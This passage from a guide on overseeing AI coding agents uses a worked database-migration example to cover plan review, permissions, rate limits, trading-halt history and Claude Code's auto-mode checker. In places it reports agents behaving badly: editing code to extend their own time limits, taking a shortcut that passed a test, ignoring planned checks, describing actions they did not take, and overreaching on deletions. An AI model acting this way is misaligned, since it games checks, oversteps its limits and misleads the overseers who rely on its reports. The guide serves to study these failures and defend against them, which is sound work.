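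Deleting the old database requires a 30-minute review of whether the copying worked, which raises the total to 350 minutes, or 73% of the job. Five minutes may also be too short for a sub-task choice. If each choice took 10.8 minutes, the average Dissanayake and colleagues recorded for people to find and fix a defect, the 40 sub-task choices alone would take the engineer 432 minutes. The plan decisions would bring the total to 552 minutes, or 115% of the job.

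Reviews can overlap even when the engineer has enough total time for all of them. While the engineer spends 30 minutes on a plan decision, the agent makes two or three sub-task choices. If the effects of one appear just as the plan review starts, the engineer can't begin the five-minute review of that choice until 30 minutes later, so dealing with it takes 35 minutes instead of five. Early in the job this delay does no harm, because the old database still exists, but near the end the agent could delete the database before the engineer finishes.

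Making the agent wait for permission to delete the database solves this problem for every batch at once. The engineer can then finish any outstanding reviews while the copies can still be repaired.

### Assigning a check to each decision

The engineer should first reserve time for the decisions that most need a person. Four plan decisions and the deletion take 150 minutes, which leaves 186 minutes within the 70% limit. Carefully inspecting ten sub-tasks would take another 108 minutes, bringing the total to 258 minutes, or 54% of the job. That would leave 78 minutes for alerts and other surprises.

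If the supervisor inspects ten of the 40 sub-tasks, the other 30 don't get a careful look. The company can accept this only if automatic checks test all 40 for serious faults, because a person who inspects a quarter of the sub-tasks will probably miss a fault that occurs in just one. If those checks don't exist, the company should build them or slow the agent down before relying on a sample.

Under this arrangement, the engineer could not take on a second migration of the same size, because two would take 108% of the day. Reviewing only the plans and deletions for both would take 300 minutes, or 63% of the day. That would leave 36 minutes for everything else, enough for three careful inspections across 80 sub-tasks. The engineer would nominally be supervising two agents but would know very little about how either did its work.

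Applying the two tests to one migration gives these assignments. A limit is a restriction that software enforces without human input. Escalation means stopping the agent and handing the decision to a person.

| Decision | Time test | Load if a person reviews every one | Assigned check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy in batches instead of all at once, and other plan decisions | Fails afterwards; passes if the engineer reviews the plan first | 120 minutes | Review beforehand |
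| Do the billing addresses next, and other sub-task choices | Passes | 200 to 432 minutes | Later inspection of about ten, while the old database still exists |
| Copy one batch of records | Passes for missing records; fails for blank addresses | 800 minutes | Limit: the agent can't mark a batch as complete until software has compared its contents with the original |
| Delete the old database | Fails afterwards; passes if the agent waits | 30 minutes | Escalation: the agent stops until the engineer has checked the copy and approved the deletion |

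## Review plans and standing rules before the agent acts

On average, each of the migration's four plan decisions governs 600 actions. A 30-minute review of one plan decision therefore takes the engineer three seconds per action, while reviewing the actions one by one would take 20 seconds each. A standing rule saves even more time, because the engineer writes it once and it applies to all 2,400 actions and to the next migration. These savings are worthwhile only if the agent's actions follow the plan and the engineer can tell from the plan what could go wrong.

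### What a reviewable plan contains

An agent needs a plan's full list of files and commands, while a reviewer needs to know the plan's assumptions and which steps would be hard to undo. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners, whose agents usually put everything in one long document. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or let plans through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could reverse the work or expected to check the result. One spent less than five minutes on a plan and then read the resulting code line by line.

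Reading a plan carefully doesn't always reveal its flaws. Another interviewee's agent proposed a dependency that a network restriction made impossible, and the restriction was documented only deep in another team's wiki. Nothing in the plan showed that the agent hadn't looked there.

Felder and colleagues built a tool, also called Waypoint, that has the agent write its plan in a fixed form. The plan opens with the expected result, what the job leaves out, and what the agent inspected or couldn't reach. It labels each important assumption by its support: something the agent saw in the code, a claim from a named source, a test planned for later, or nothing. If the code doesn't support an assumption, the plan must either include a test of it or state what happens if it is false. The plan also gives reasons for unusual choices and lists the alternatives the agent rejected. Each stage ends with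 pass-or-fail checks, some of which only a person can decide. The detailed commands stay in the plan but are collapsed.

Fixed headings also make omissions easier to notice, because a reviewer can see an empty heading but may overlook a step that was never written. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested people on AI-written plans with plausible errors, including missing and unnecessary steps.

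An agent that can do lasting damage needs two more headings, for irreversible steps and for conditions under which it must stop. A plan for the migration might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Every customer record is in the new database with the same contents as in the old one, including edits made during the job |
| Out of scope | The new database's validation rules; data belonging to other systems |
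| Not inspected | Other departments' programs that may read the old database |
| Assumption 1 | The new database accepts addresses in the old format but stores them as blanks. Evidence: ten records on a test copy |
| Assumption 2 | Nothing else uses the old database. No evidence; if false, another system breaks after the deletion |
| Order of work | For each table, convert the format where needed, copy in batches and compare the contents. At the end, copy any records that customers have edited since and compare again |
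| Irreversible step | Delete the old database, after the engineer has checked the copy and approved |
| Stop and ask if | An assumption proves false; copying a batch a second time doesn't remove a difference; disk use between batches passes 85% |

The engineer can see straight away that the second assumption has no support and ask the billing department about it. The agent could not have found that answer by searching the code. The last step in the order of work deals with the customer edits that copying in batches would otherwise miss.

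### The Waypoint experiment

Felder and colleagues had 16 developers each plan two features for an open-source bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and the other with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Agents then carried out all 32 plans without human intervention.

| Result | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise the plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
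| Requests for tests, checks or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Requests to correct or add required behaviour | 7 | 15 |
| Requests about how the plan was presented | 12 | 7 |
| Requests in accepted plans that the agent carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |

Six of the seven requests that agents ignored in the ordinary mode concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages, which are steps meant to catch the agents' own mistakes. All 32 results still passed the researchers' tests of the two features, including one where the agent stopped early and left out the planned web and mobile changes.

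These counts come from a small group, and the two kinds of plan contained different kinds of request. Waypoint also instructed the agent to attach evidence to each check as it worked, so those instructions may explain the better record more than the review does. The developers were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan without further changes, but they did no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan. A clearer plan may therefore raise a reviewer's confidence more than their understanding.

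### Rules, values and escalation conditions

A plan covers one job. Baum and colleagues describe a longer-lasting arrangement in which a person sets the terms for an agent's work beforehand, lets it run, inspects what it did and revises the terms. They call these terms a normative agenda, and they argue that the arrangement is compatible with Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. An agenda has four kinds of content, shown here with entries for the migration:

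- Purposes: move the records, and put accuracy before finishing on time.
- Boundaries: read the old database and write to the new one, but leave the validation rules alone.
- Considerations: customers shouldn't lose anything because the company changed its software.
- Escalation conditions: hand the decision back when two purposes conflict or the agent meets a kind of record it hasn't seen before.

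The considerations are needed because no list of rules covers every case. A fact that supports an action in one situation can count against it in another. An agent should retry a batch that failed because of a brief network fault, but if the batch failed because the old database is overloaded, retrying makes things worse for the customers using it. An agent that knows only the rule "retry failed batches" has no basis for telling the two cases apart, but one that also knows the reason for the rule might.

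The person setting the terms won't think of everything either. Baum and colleagues use the example of an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It declines meetings when the diary is full, and each refusal is reasonable. But after a week, most of the refusals have gone to students, who tend to ask at short notice. The research leader never wrote down that students come first, and notices the missing rule only when looking at the whole week. Whoever inspects the agent's work therefore has to look for patterns across many actions as well as errors in single ones, and the next version of the agenda should include what they find.

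### Proximal and distal reasons

Baum and colleagues base this account on a distinction drawn by the philosophers Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio. Proximal reasons are close to an act in time and narrow in scope, such as the intention to brake now. Distal reasons are broader and further from the act, such as a plan to get home safely, a value, or a duty that comes with a job. A self-driving car can respond perfectly to every reason to brake, merge or give way and still aim for a quick trip when its owner cares more about arriving safely.

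The distinction belongs to a theory of meaningful human control, which requires a system to track the relevant reasons of the relevant people. A system tracks a reason if a change in the reason would change the system's behaviour. An approval prompt deals with a proximal reason, whether to run this command now. The agent's distal reasons have to be in place before it starts, because a reviewer may not be able to tell from a single command that they are missing.

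This definition suggests a test. An engineer gives the agent the same job twice on a copy of the data, once with "accuracy before speed" and once with "speed before accuracy", and compares the plans and logs. If the agent skips the same comparisons both times, the instruction to put accuracy first has no effect on its work.

Baum and colleagues also want the agenda to express the reasons that come with a person's role, rather than private preferences. The engineer might like the job to finish before dinner, but being in charge of customer data gives them reason to keep the data safe even if the job runs late.

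### Four ways the arrangement can fail

Baum and colleagues name four failures, each at a different point between the writing of the agenda and the inspection of the results:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example from the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The terms are incomplete or wrong for the job | Nobody writes down that customers' edits during the job must survive |
| Translation | The software doesn't put the terms into a form the agent can act on | The engineer forbids changes to the validation rules, but the running session keeps the old instructions |
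| Compliance | The agent doesn't act within the terms | The agent has the new instructions and loosens the validation rules anyway |
| Inspection | Nobody compares the agent's work with the terms | The log shows the loosened rules, but nobody reads it |

Passi and Singh recount a compliance failure from 2024 involving The AI Scientist, an agent from Sakana AI that had a time limit for each experiment. When experiments ran over, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A clearer rule would probably not have helped, since the agent could change the limit itself.

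The table also helps settle who must account for the damage. Baum and colleagues assign specification failures and careless inspection to the person in charge, and translation and compliance failures to the provider of the system. Logs that are too poor to inspect are also the provider's failure. Even when nobody was at fault, the person in charge still owes an explanation to those affected, which is different from deserving blame.

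### The objection that control is an illusion

A company could keep a well-written agenda, inspect on schedule and file every revision without changing what its agent does. These steps might even make matters worse by making it look as if people had approved decisions that nobody controlled.

Baum and colleagues acknowledge the risk and argue that their framework makes it easier to detect. An agenda that gives reasons is harder to fake than a checklist. An inspection that follows the agent's whole course of action does more than produce a record. And a person who has to answer for the outcome can't meet that duty by pointing to the paperwork. They concede that an agenda could still have the problem despite these safeguards. They would postpone the use of any high-risk agent that people can't oversee in this way with current technology.

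The reply is only partly convincing. A language model can now write a thoughtful-looking agenda, complete with reasons, in a few seconds, so the document is weak evidence of thought. Having to answer afterwards may encourage care, but it can't undo harm such as the deletion of a database. Comparing whole runs with the agenda is the strongest part of the reply, because it can show whether the rules had any effect. The account is philosophical and includes no trial.

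Software can easily record an approval that no person reviewed. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose a design for keeping agents within declared limits, with checkpoints for human review. They ran three example applications 50 times each, using a script to approve every checkpoint so that the runs could finish unattended. They disclose this and their log records it, but a company that kept only a list of approvals couldn't tell whether a script or an attentive engineer had given them.

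### When to review

Review is most useful once the reviewer knows enough to judge a plan but before other work is built on it. Reichel and colleagues propose deliberate pacing as a way to choose when to review. They distinguish speed, which is output per unit of time, from pace, which is how that speed is spread over time. An agent could work at full speed for most of the day and still pause before acting on an important choice, or hold back later work until someone has reviewed that choice.

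The engineer would do better to review the decision to copy in batches after the first sub-task than before the agent starts or after two hours. Before the agent starts, there is nothing to redo if the plan changes, but nobody knows yet how the method performs on real records. After two hours, there are plenty of results, but changing the plan would mean redoing 600 actions, twice what the company will accept. With a review after the first sub-task, the agent would work for 12 minutes, take 60 actions and pause for the 30-minute review. If the agent kept working, it would take another 150 actions during the review, so the engineer would have to start within the first half hour to stay within the limit of 300.

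An agent can pause part of its work and continue the rest. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a workflow in which the agent checks its plan for unresolved choices before carrying it out. If a choice matters, the agent asks about it before starting the work that depends on it. In the migration, the agent could copy tables that contain no addresses while the engineer decides how to handle address formats.

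Deliberate pacing is still only a proposal for research. Reichel and colleagues based it on 20 sources about why people slow down software development. Twelve of the 20 come from outside the academic literature, and nearly all 20 were written on the assumption that developers write the code themselves. Reichel and colleagues plan to compare continuous monitoring, deliberate pauses and review after the work is done. They also expect reviews at different stages to depend on one another, since even a perfect review of finished code can't make up for requirements that left out what users need. The timings in the migration example follow from invented figures, so they don't show that a pause after the first sub-task works best in general.

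### The gap between plan and execution

Even a well-timed review covers only what the plan describes. Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user asks for and what the agent does. They observed it in a computational biology laboratory, where a team was testing how well coding agents handle ordinary research tasks.

In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The scientists expected it to calculate an average for each fly and then average those results across the group. Instead, the agent used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted error and the agent passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

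Another task involved labelling when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. Python usually counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code runs without errors and the graph looks normal, but each label describes the wrong moment. The lead researcher could quickly check for larger mistakes by seeing whether the left and right legs alternated, as they should in a walking fly. That check would miss a one-frame shift because the legs would still alternate.

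A reviewer could have approved a plan to "compare average speeds with the light on and off" without foreseeing the first shortcut. The obvious remedy is to specify more of the method, but the team argued about how much. Short instructions left the agent to work out the method, while long ones risked giving it the solution and spoiling the test. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the short instructions and cost more to run with the long ones.

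A company doesn't mind giving its agent the solution, but someone has to write it down. This is most worthwhile where a wrong method can produce a result that looks right. The instruction "Check the copy" would let the agent count rows and miss the blank addresses, while "Compare the contents of each record" is only three words longer and rules that out. These cases come from a single laboratory, so they are evidence that such failures happen, but not of how often.

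### Detecting that the agent has left the plan

Users often complain that agents depart from agreed plans. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) sorted failures that users had described on Reddit and found that 11.5% were departures from an agreed plan and another 13.0% were broken instructions. People tend to post about unusual or annoying experiences, so these are shares of complaints rather than rates of failure. In a separate survey of 73 users, respondents thought the more severe kinds of failure were also harder to notice.

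Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, developed a way to score how closely an agent follows its plan. They examined 21,120 runs in which agents tried to fix software bugs. The standard plan had four steps: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix it, and check the fix. The score combines three numbers:

*score = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)*

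Coverage is the share of planned steps that appear at least once. Order is the largest share of planned steps whose first appearances are in the right sequence. Fidelity is the number of kinds of step in the plan divided by the sum of that number and the number of other kinds the agent added. An agent that finds the code and fixes it without running either test has a coverage of 0.5, an order of 0.5 and a fidelity of 1, for a score of 0.63.

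This score would miss the change that matters if it were applied to a whole sub-task in the migration. The plan for the billing addresses is to convert, copy and compare. The agent converted the first 15 of the 30 batches but only copied and compared the rest. Each step still appears at least once and in the right order, so the sub-task scores a perfect 1. Scoring each batch separately reveals the problem, because the 15 unconverted batches each have a coverage and an order of two thirds and score 0.76. The score should therefore cover the smallest unit of work to which the whole plan applies.

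Departing from the plan isn't always a mistake. Liu and colleagues found bugs that agents fixed only without the plan, in some cases because the plan required a test that the agents kept getting wrong. But removing the plan lowered the overall success rate of all four models, and repeating it every five steps raised the rate. In the migration, that would mean a reminder every minute. The models were small or already dated by late 2026, so the scoring method is more useful today than their scores.

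The comparison should use the commands that ran and the data that changed, not the agent's account. In a small preliminary study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most common agent error was carrying out a different action from the one the agent described.

Three other signs are worth an automatic alert: a change to anything the plan lists as out of scope, a result that contradicts an assumption (such as an old-format address that copies correctly), and any statement by the agent about "all remaining" work. The agent used that phrase in the log when it announced that it would stop converting formats.

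### When a changed plan needs fresh approval

If every small change needed approval, the engineer would be back to answering prompts. In Luo and Leon-Garcia's design, an agent system may reorganise its own work, for example by adding helpers, as long as a fixed program confirms that the change is within the approved limits. The system can't widen those limits itself, so someone else has to authorise a new version.

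Felder and colleagues suggest approving a plan again when its scope, assumptions or supporting evidence change. Combining this with the company's limit on repeated work gives a workable rule. A change needs new approval if it goes outside the plan's scope, contradicts an assumption, removes a check, adds or brings forward an irreversible step, or would take more than 300 actions to undo.

| Change during the migration | Fresh approval? | Reason |
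|---|---|---|
| Copy the shipping addresses before the billing addresses | No | Neither depends on the other |
| Halve the size of each batch | No | The method and the checks stay the same |
| Stop converting address formats | Yes | Contradicts the first assumption |
| Count rows instead of comparing contents | Yes | Removes a check |
| Loosen the validation rules | Yes | Out of scope |
| Delete the old database table by table as copying proceeds | Yes | Brings forward an irreversible step |

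Several small changes can add up to a large one, so each revision should be compared with the version the engineer last approved, not with the agent's previous draft. Otherwise the agent could halve the batches, then drop the second attempt at each, then skip the comparison for small batches, and each change would look minor on its own.

These reviews also have to fit into the day. After the planned reviews and ten sub-task inspections, the engineer has 78 minutes left within the 70% limit. If the engineer rejected 39% of plans, as Claude Code users do, and each rejected plan needed one more full review, the repeat reviews for four plans would take about 47 minutes, leaving time for one more 30-minute review. Showing the engineer only what has changed since the approved version, along with any assumption it affects, would save review time. If the agent still needs fresh approval every hour,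 the job probably wasn't understood well enough to plan, and a trial run on a test copy would be a better use of the day.

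## Limit the fast actions that no person can check in time

The agent in the migration waits for the engineer's approval before it deletes the old database, but the customers' data still depends on a single decision by one person. The company can reduce the risk by lengthening the reversal window, so people have time to discover a mistake, or by having software limit what the agent does, so nobody has to react in time.

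### A deletion that stays open for seven days

The deletion takes one second only because the database server carries it out immediately. The company could split it into two steps. First, the agent's account would mark the database for deletion, which takes it offline. A week later, a separate scheduled program that the agent has no permission to change would erase the database.

| Time | Event | Way back |
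|---|---|---|
| 7.5 hours into the job, once the engineer approves | The agent marks the old database for deletion and the server cuts off access to it | Restore access, which takes a minute |
| Days 1 to 6 | Any program that still needs the old database fails and reports an error | Restore access, or copy the missing records across |
| Day 6 | The engineer gets a list of those errors and a reminder of the date | Extend the period |
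| Day 7 | The scheduled program erases the database | None |

The reversal window grows from nothing to seven days. Taking the database offline also reveals some faults sooner. The migration plan assumed, without evidence, that nothing else used the old database. If a nightly report does use it, the report fails on the first night and the company has six days to fix it. Leaving the database in use for a week and then erasing it would hide that fault until the database was gone.

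Seven days isn't long enough to catch every error. Software compares the contents of each batch during the job, which should catch blank addresses. But if that comparison is faulty, nobody would notice the blanks until the billing run two weeks later. The company could keep the database for three weeks, or it could do a trial billing run on the first day, preparing the invoices without sending them. The trial would expose the blanks within one day instead of two weeks, leaving almost six days for review and repair.

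Switching back to the old database also does more damage as the week passes. By day 6, it would lose six days of customers' edits, so the engineer would do better to fill in the new database's missing values from the old copy. Keeping a second copy of customer data also takes up storage, gives thieves another target and could conflict with a duty to erase the data by a certain date.

Someone also has to decide what the program does on day 7 if nobody has answered the reminder. In Baum and Laux's terms, the arrangement is a switch if the program erases the database anyway and a gate if it waits for approval. A switch is reasonable once the trial billing run has succeeded, but until then the program should wait for approval.

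### Delays, trial runs and staged release

Nobody can recall a sent message, so recoverable deletion doesn't help with email. The company could hold outgoing emails for 30 minutes, but unless someone checks them in that time, a thousand customers will still get the wrong price.

A trial run carries out an action on a copy, or lists what a command would do without doing it. It can show that a delete command covers more tables than the engineer intended, but not which other departments rely on the live data, because those departments aren't connected to the copy.

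In a staged release, the company applies a change to a few customers first and to the rest later. This works well for common faults but often misses rare ones. If a fault affects one customer in 1,000, a first stage of 200 customers has only an 18% chance of including anyone affected, compared with 86% for a first stage of 2,000. Each stage also has to last long enough for the fault to show. For example, a one-day stage won't reveal billing faults unless the company runs the billing program that day.

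### Permissions and rate limits

An agent can't erase a database if its account lacks permission to do so, however badly the agent reasons. The migration needs permission to read the old database, write to the new one and mark the old one for deletion. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code distinguishes this kind of limit from approval. Permission modes determine whether the agent asks before an action, while a sandbox, an isolated environment for running commands, determines what the action can reach.

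A written instruction gives much weaker protection. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that developers write in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for Claude Code. An automatic classifier estimated that the tool's built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of these rules, though the human labels used to check the classifier suggest a lower figure. The controls can block a command, a file path or a web domain, but they can't enforce a rule such as "never commit secrets" because permission patterns don't inspect what a file contains.

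Permissions can also be too tight. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested language models that choose the permissions for each task. RoBERTa-large withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and Claude Haiku did so in 11%. Haiku let more tasks finish but left more risk from unneeded permissions. For a single job like the migration, the engineer can write the permission list by hand and correct it after a trial run.

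Rate limits suit actions that do little harm one at a time. The company can work out a limit from the loss it would accept:

*highest safe rate = acceptable loss / (time to visibility + review time)*

The company is willing to redo at most 300 actions. Missing records can take 12 minutes to show up, and the engineer needs another nine to deal with them, for a total of 21 minutes. The highest safe rate is therefore 300/21, or about 14 actions a minute. The agent normally takes five actions a minute, so the limit wouldn't slow it down. Without a limit, a burst of 50 actions a minute could leave 1,050 to redo after 21 minutes.

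That calculation fails if the engineer is at lunch. A cumulative limit doesn't depend on anyone's reaction time, because the agent stops after 300 actions unless a comparison has confirmed them. Spending limits work the same way. With a cap of $50 an hour, the agent can spend $400 over an eight-hour job, while a total cap of $50 holds no matter how long the agent runs unchecked. Neither limit protects against the deletion, which counts as one action and costs almost nothing to run.

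### The Flash Crash of May 2010

Financial markets have already had to limit software that acts faster than people can follow. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in little over half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. That account centres on the E-mini, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index.

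| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A fund company's program starts to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 of them while the price falls rapidly |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the level at the start of the day; the exchange's software pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, the price steadies and soon begins to recover |
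| By 3:00 | Since 2:40, traders have made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 other securities at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier price |

The selling program did have a rate limit, a target of 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. But trading volume rises in a panic, so the limit let the program sell faster when it should have slowed down. On average the program sold about 45 contracts a second, enough to use up the remaining buy orders in 23 seconds.

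The five-second pause stopped trades while still letting people and programs place, change or cancel orders, though it was too short for anyone to diagnose the problem. The exchange then reopened with an auction, as it does at the start of each day. An equivalent for the migration would block the agent from writing to the live database but let it keep reading, and would let the engineer make repairs.

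The pause covered only the E-mini, and trades at absurd prices continued elsewhere. Similarly, halting one agent doesn't stop other programs from acting on bad data it has already written. A single event can't prove that the pause caused the recovery. Kirilenko and colleagues also note that analysts disagree about how the selling program traded.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Two years later, a faulty trading system at the broker Knight Capital ran for about 45 minutes before anyone stopped it. This account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

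| Time on 1 August 2012 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:01 a.m. | An internal system starts sending emails that name an error in Knight's order router; staff receive 97 before the market opens, and nobody acts on them |
| 9:30 | The market opens, and one of the router's eight servers sends out orders without stopping; senior staff see large positions building up |
| During the next 45 minutes | Staff look for the fault while the system keeps trading; they remove new code from the seven working servers, which makes the problem worse |
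| After about 45 minutes | Knight stops the orders, with 4 million trades made in 154 stocks |

Customers had placed 212 orders. Knight lost more than $460 million.

The cause was a missed step in a staged release. From 27 July, Knight installed new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician skipped the eighth server and no second person checked the work. That server kept an old function that could no longer detect when an order was complete. The trading programme that needed the new code didn't open until 1 August, so the earlier stages couldn't test the code on that programme's orders.

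Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected. The limit might have contained the damage, but no software enforced it. Staff had to watch a monitoring tool that didn't display the limits, raised no alarms and lagged when trading was heavy. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, growing by an average of $2.5 million a second. If they all went through that account, it would have passed its limit in about a second.

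Another control was automatic, but it limited the price of each order, and the problem was the number of orders. Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The SEC also faulted the firm for giving its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. An SEC rule already required brokers to have controls to prevent orders above preset financial limits.

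For an agent, both the missing comparison and the unenforced limit are easy to fix before an incident. An engineer who discovers during an incident that a limit is displayed on a dashboard but not enforced has the same problem Knight had.

### How trading halts work now

The US investor guide *stock market circuit breakers* describes the current American rules. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) describes the rules for the KOSPI, South Korea's main share index.

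| Market | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| All US shares | S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% in a day, before 3:25 p.m. | 15-minute halt |
| All US shares | S&P 500 falls 20% in a day | Closed for the day |
| One US share | Price stays at the edge of its permitted band for 15 seconds | Five-minute pause |
| Seoul | Index falls 8% or 15% | 20-minute halt, then a 10-minute auction |
| Seoul | Index falls 20% | Closed for the day |

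A single US share can trade only within a band set around its average price over the previous five minutes. All these triggers are numbers that software can measure without working out why prices are falling. Similar triggers could pause an agent briefly when its error rate doubles and stop it completely when the rate reaches ten times the usual level.

A halt gives people time to respond but doesn't remove the cause. Seoul's exchange halted trading on 28 July 2026 as investors sold technology shares. The next day the index fell by more than 8% again, and the exchange halted trading again (The Korea Times, *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026). Another halt followed on 15 October, according to Silva's *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading* (2026). An agent that stops because of a bad plan will probably follow the same plan when it resumes, unless someone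 has changed it.

### The Simplex design

Some systems can't simply halt. An aircraft has to keep flying, so its fallback must be able to fly it. The Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in a 2001 paper summarised by Crenshaw (2008), pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts:

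- The high-performance controller normally runs the system, without any guarantee of safety.
- The safe controller handles dangerous situations, often just by halting.
- The monitor decides which of them has control.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) adds that the monitor can hand control back once the system is safe and stable.

The monitor has to act while the safe controller can still bring the system back without breaking a limit. Engineers therefore work out the set of states from which this is possible, called the safe region. In the migration, the plan is already capped at 85% of the disk to leave room for temporary files within the 90% limit. If the monitor checks once a minute and the disk can fill by another 1% in that time, the monitor has to step in at 84%. A monitor that checks less often would have to step in earlier.

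This limits how much use the company gets from the complex controller. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that this controller can act only within the certified region. If engineers can prove only a small region safe, the safe controller takes over often. They propose calculating the region during operation, for the current conditions, and choosing among several safe controllers. Their design kept the system safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

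For the migration, the safe controller could be a short script that finishes or cancels the current batch, blocks further writes to the new database and reconnects everyone to the old one. Stopping while data is being copied does little harm because customers are still using the old database. Stopping during the switch-over is worse because half the company's programs might write to one database and half to the other, and billing would read only one. The script would then also have to copy changes from the new database back to the old one, which makes it longer and harder to verify. The script works only while the old database exists, which is another reason to keep that database for a week.

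The design fits language-model agents imperfectly. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting it to them an open question, because their failures come from faulty reasoning rather than from broken hardware or explicit errors in logic. A monitor can measure disk use, but it can't measure whether the user wanted a particular deletion. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a check on agents' changes to cloud systems. Software strictly enforces the check's approval procedure, but the judgement of whether a change makes sense is still probabilistic.

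### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode makes that kind of judgement with a separate language model, in place of most approval prompts. By 12 November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in it unless someone changed the setting, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In Anthropic's description of the design, an action takes one of three routes:

- Reading and searching files runs without a check because it changes nothing. So do commands that the user has specifically allowed, but auto mode ignores permissions broad enough to run any code.
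- Edits inside the project folder also run without a check, because version control, which stores earlier versions of files, lets the user review and undo them.
- Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the checking model.

The checking model has more than 20 rules against actions such as destroying or leaking data, weakening security and bypassing review. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent's excuses can't influence it. It also treats anything the user hasn't authorised as forbidden. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of development in the code), and the agent tried to delete branches on a shared server. The model would block that, since the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

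The check has two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no, and a slower stage reviews whatever the filter has flagged. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions missed rose from 6.6% to 17% in a small set of real cases.

At those rates, 2,400 harmless actions would cause about ten false blocks with both stages and 204 with the filter alone. After each block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. With the filter alone, the migration would reach 20 false blocks after about 47 minutes. If the agent is running unattended, there is nobody to ask, so the program shuts down, which could leave a job half finished.

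Anthropic reported serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of those under manual approval. The figures date from May and June 2026 and come from real sessions on accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, the score for deleting rows from a live database.

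Those sessions were not randomly assigned to a mode, so riskier work may have raised the manual figure. For example, *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that one engineer at the payroll software company Gusto leaves auto mode to check each action on live systems by hand. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, both modes would have the same overall rate of serious harm. The planted-command study is better evidence that the check works better than hurried clicking, because it tested both on the same commands.

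The engineer should still approve the deletion by hand, as Anthropic advises for high-stakes changes to live systems. Auto mode suits the many smaller commands around it, and hard limits can still apply in that mode. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, use auto mode but forbid recursive deletes, which remove a folder and everything in it.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

People set limits based on what they think might go wrong. In October 2011, ten months before its large failure, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. The firm restricted that system's hours, changed one of its controls and added a line to a checklist. It didn't consider whether other systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons, and the SEC criticised it for fixing only the problem that had occurred.

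Allowing an agent to take only listed actions gives some protection against unexpected ones. By default, auto mode's checking model trusts only the working folder and the online copies of the project linked to it. It blocks an agent from writing to the company's own shared storage until someone adds that storage to the settings, according to Anthropic's documentation. This approach causes more false blocks, especially in the first few days.

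The engineer has to find time to answer questions about blocked actions. The expected repeat reviews of plans reduce the reserve from 78 minutes to 31, which is enough for six questions at five minutes each. If a trial run produces more than six, the engineer should correct the permissions before the real job starts.

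## Decide when the agent must stop for a person and what to inspect afterwards

The engineer also has to decide when the agent should stop during the job. Check-ins every half hour are easy to plan, but many would interrupt the engineer for nothing, and a problem could grow for almost half an hour before the next check-in. Software can instead monitor the agent and call the engineer only when something measurable changes.

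### Fixed intervals and triggers

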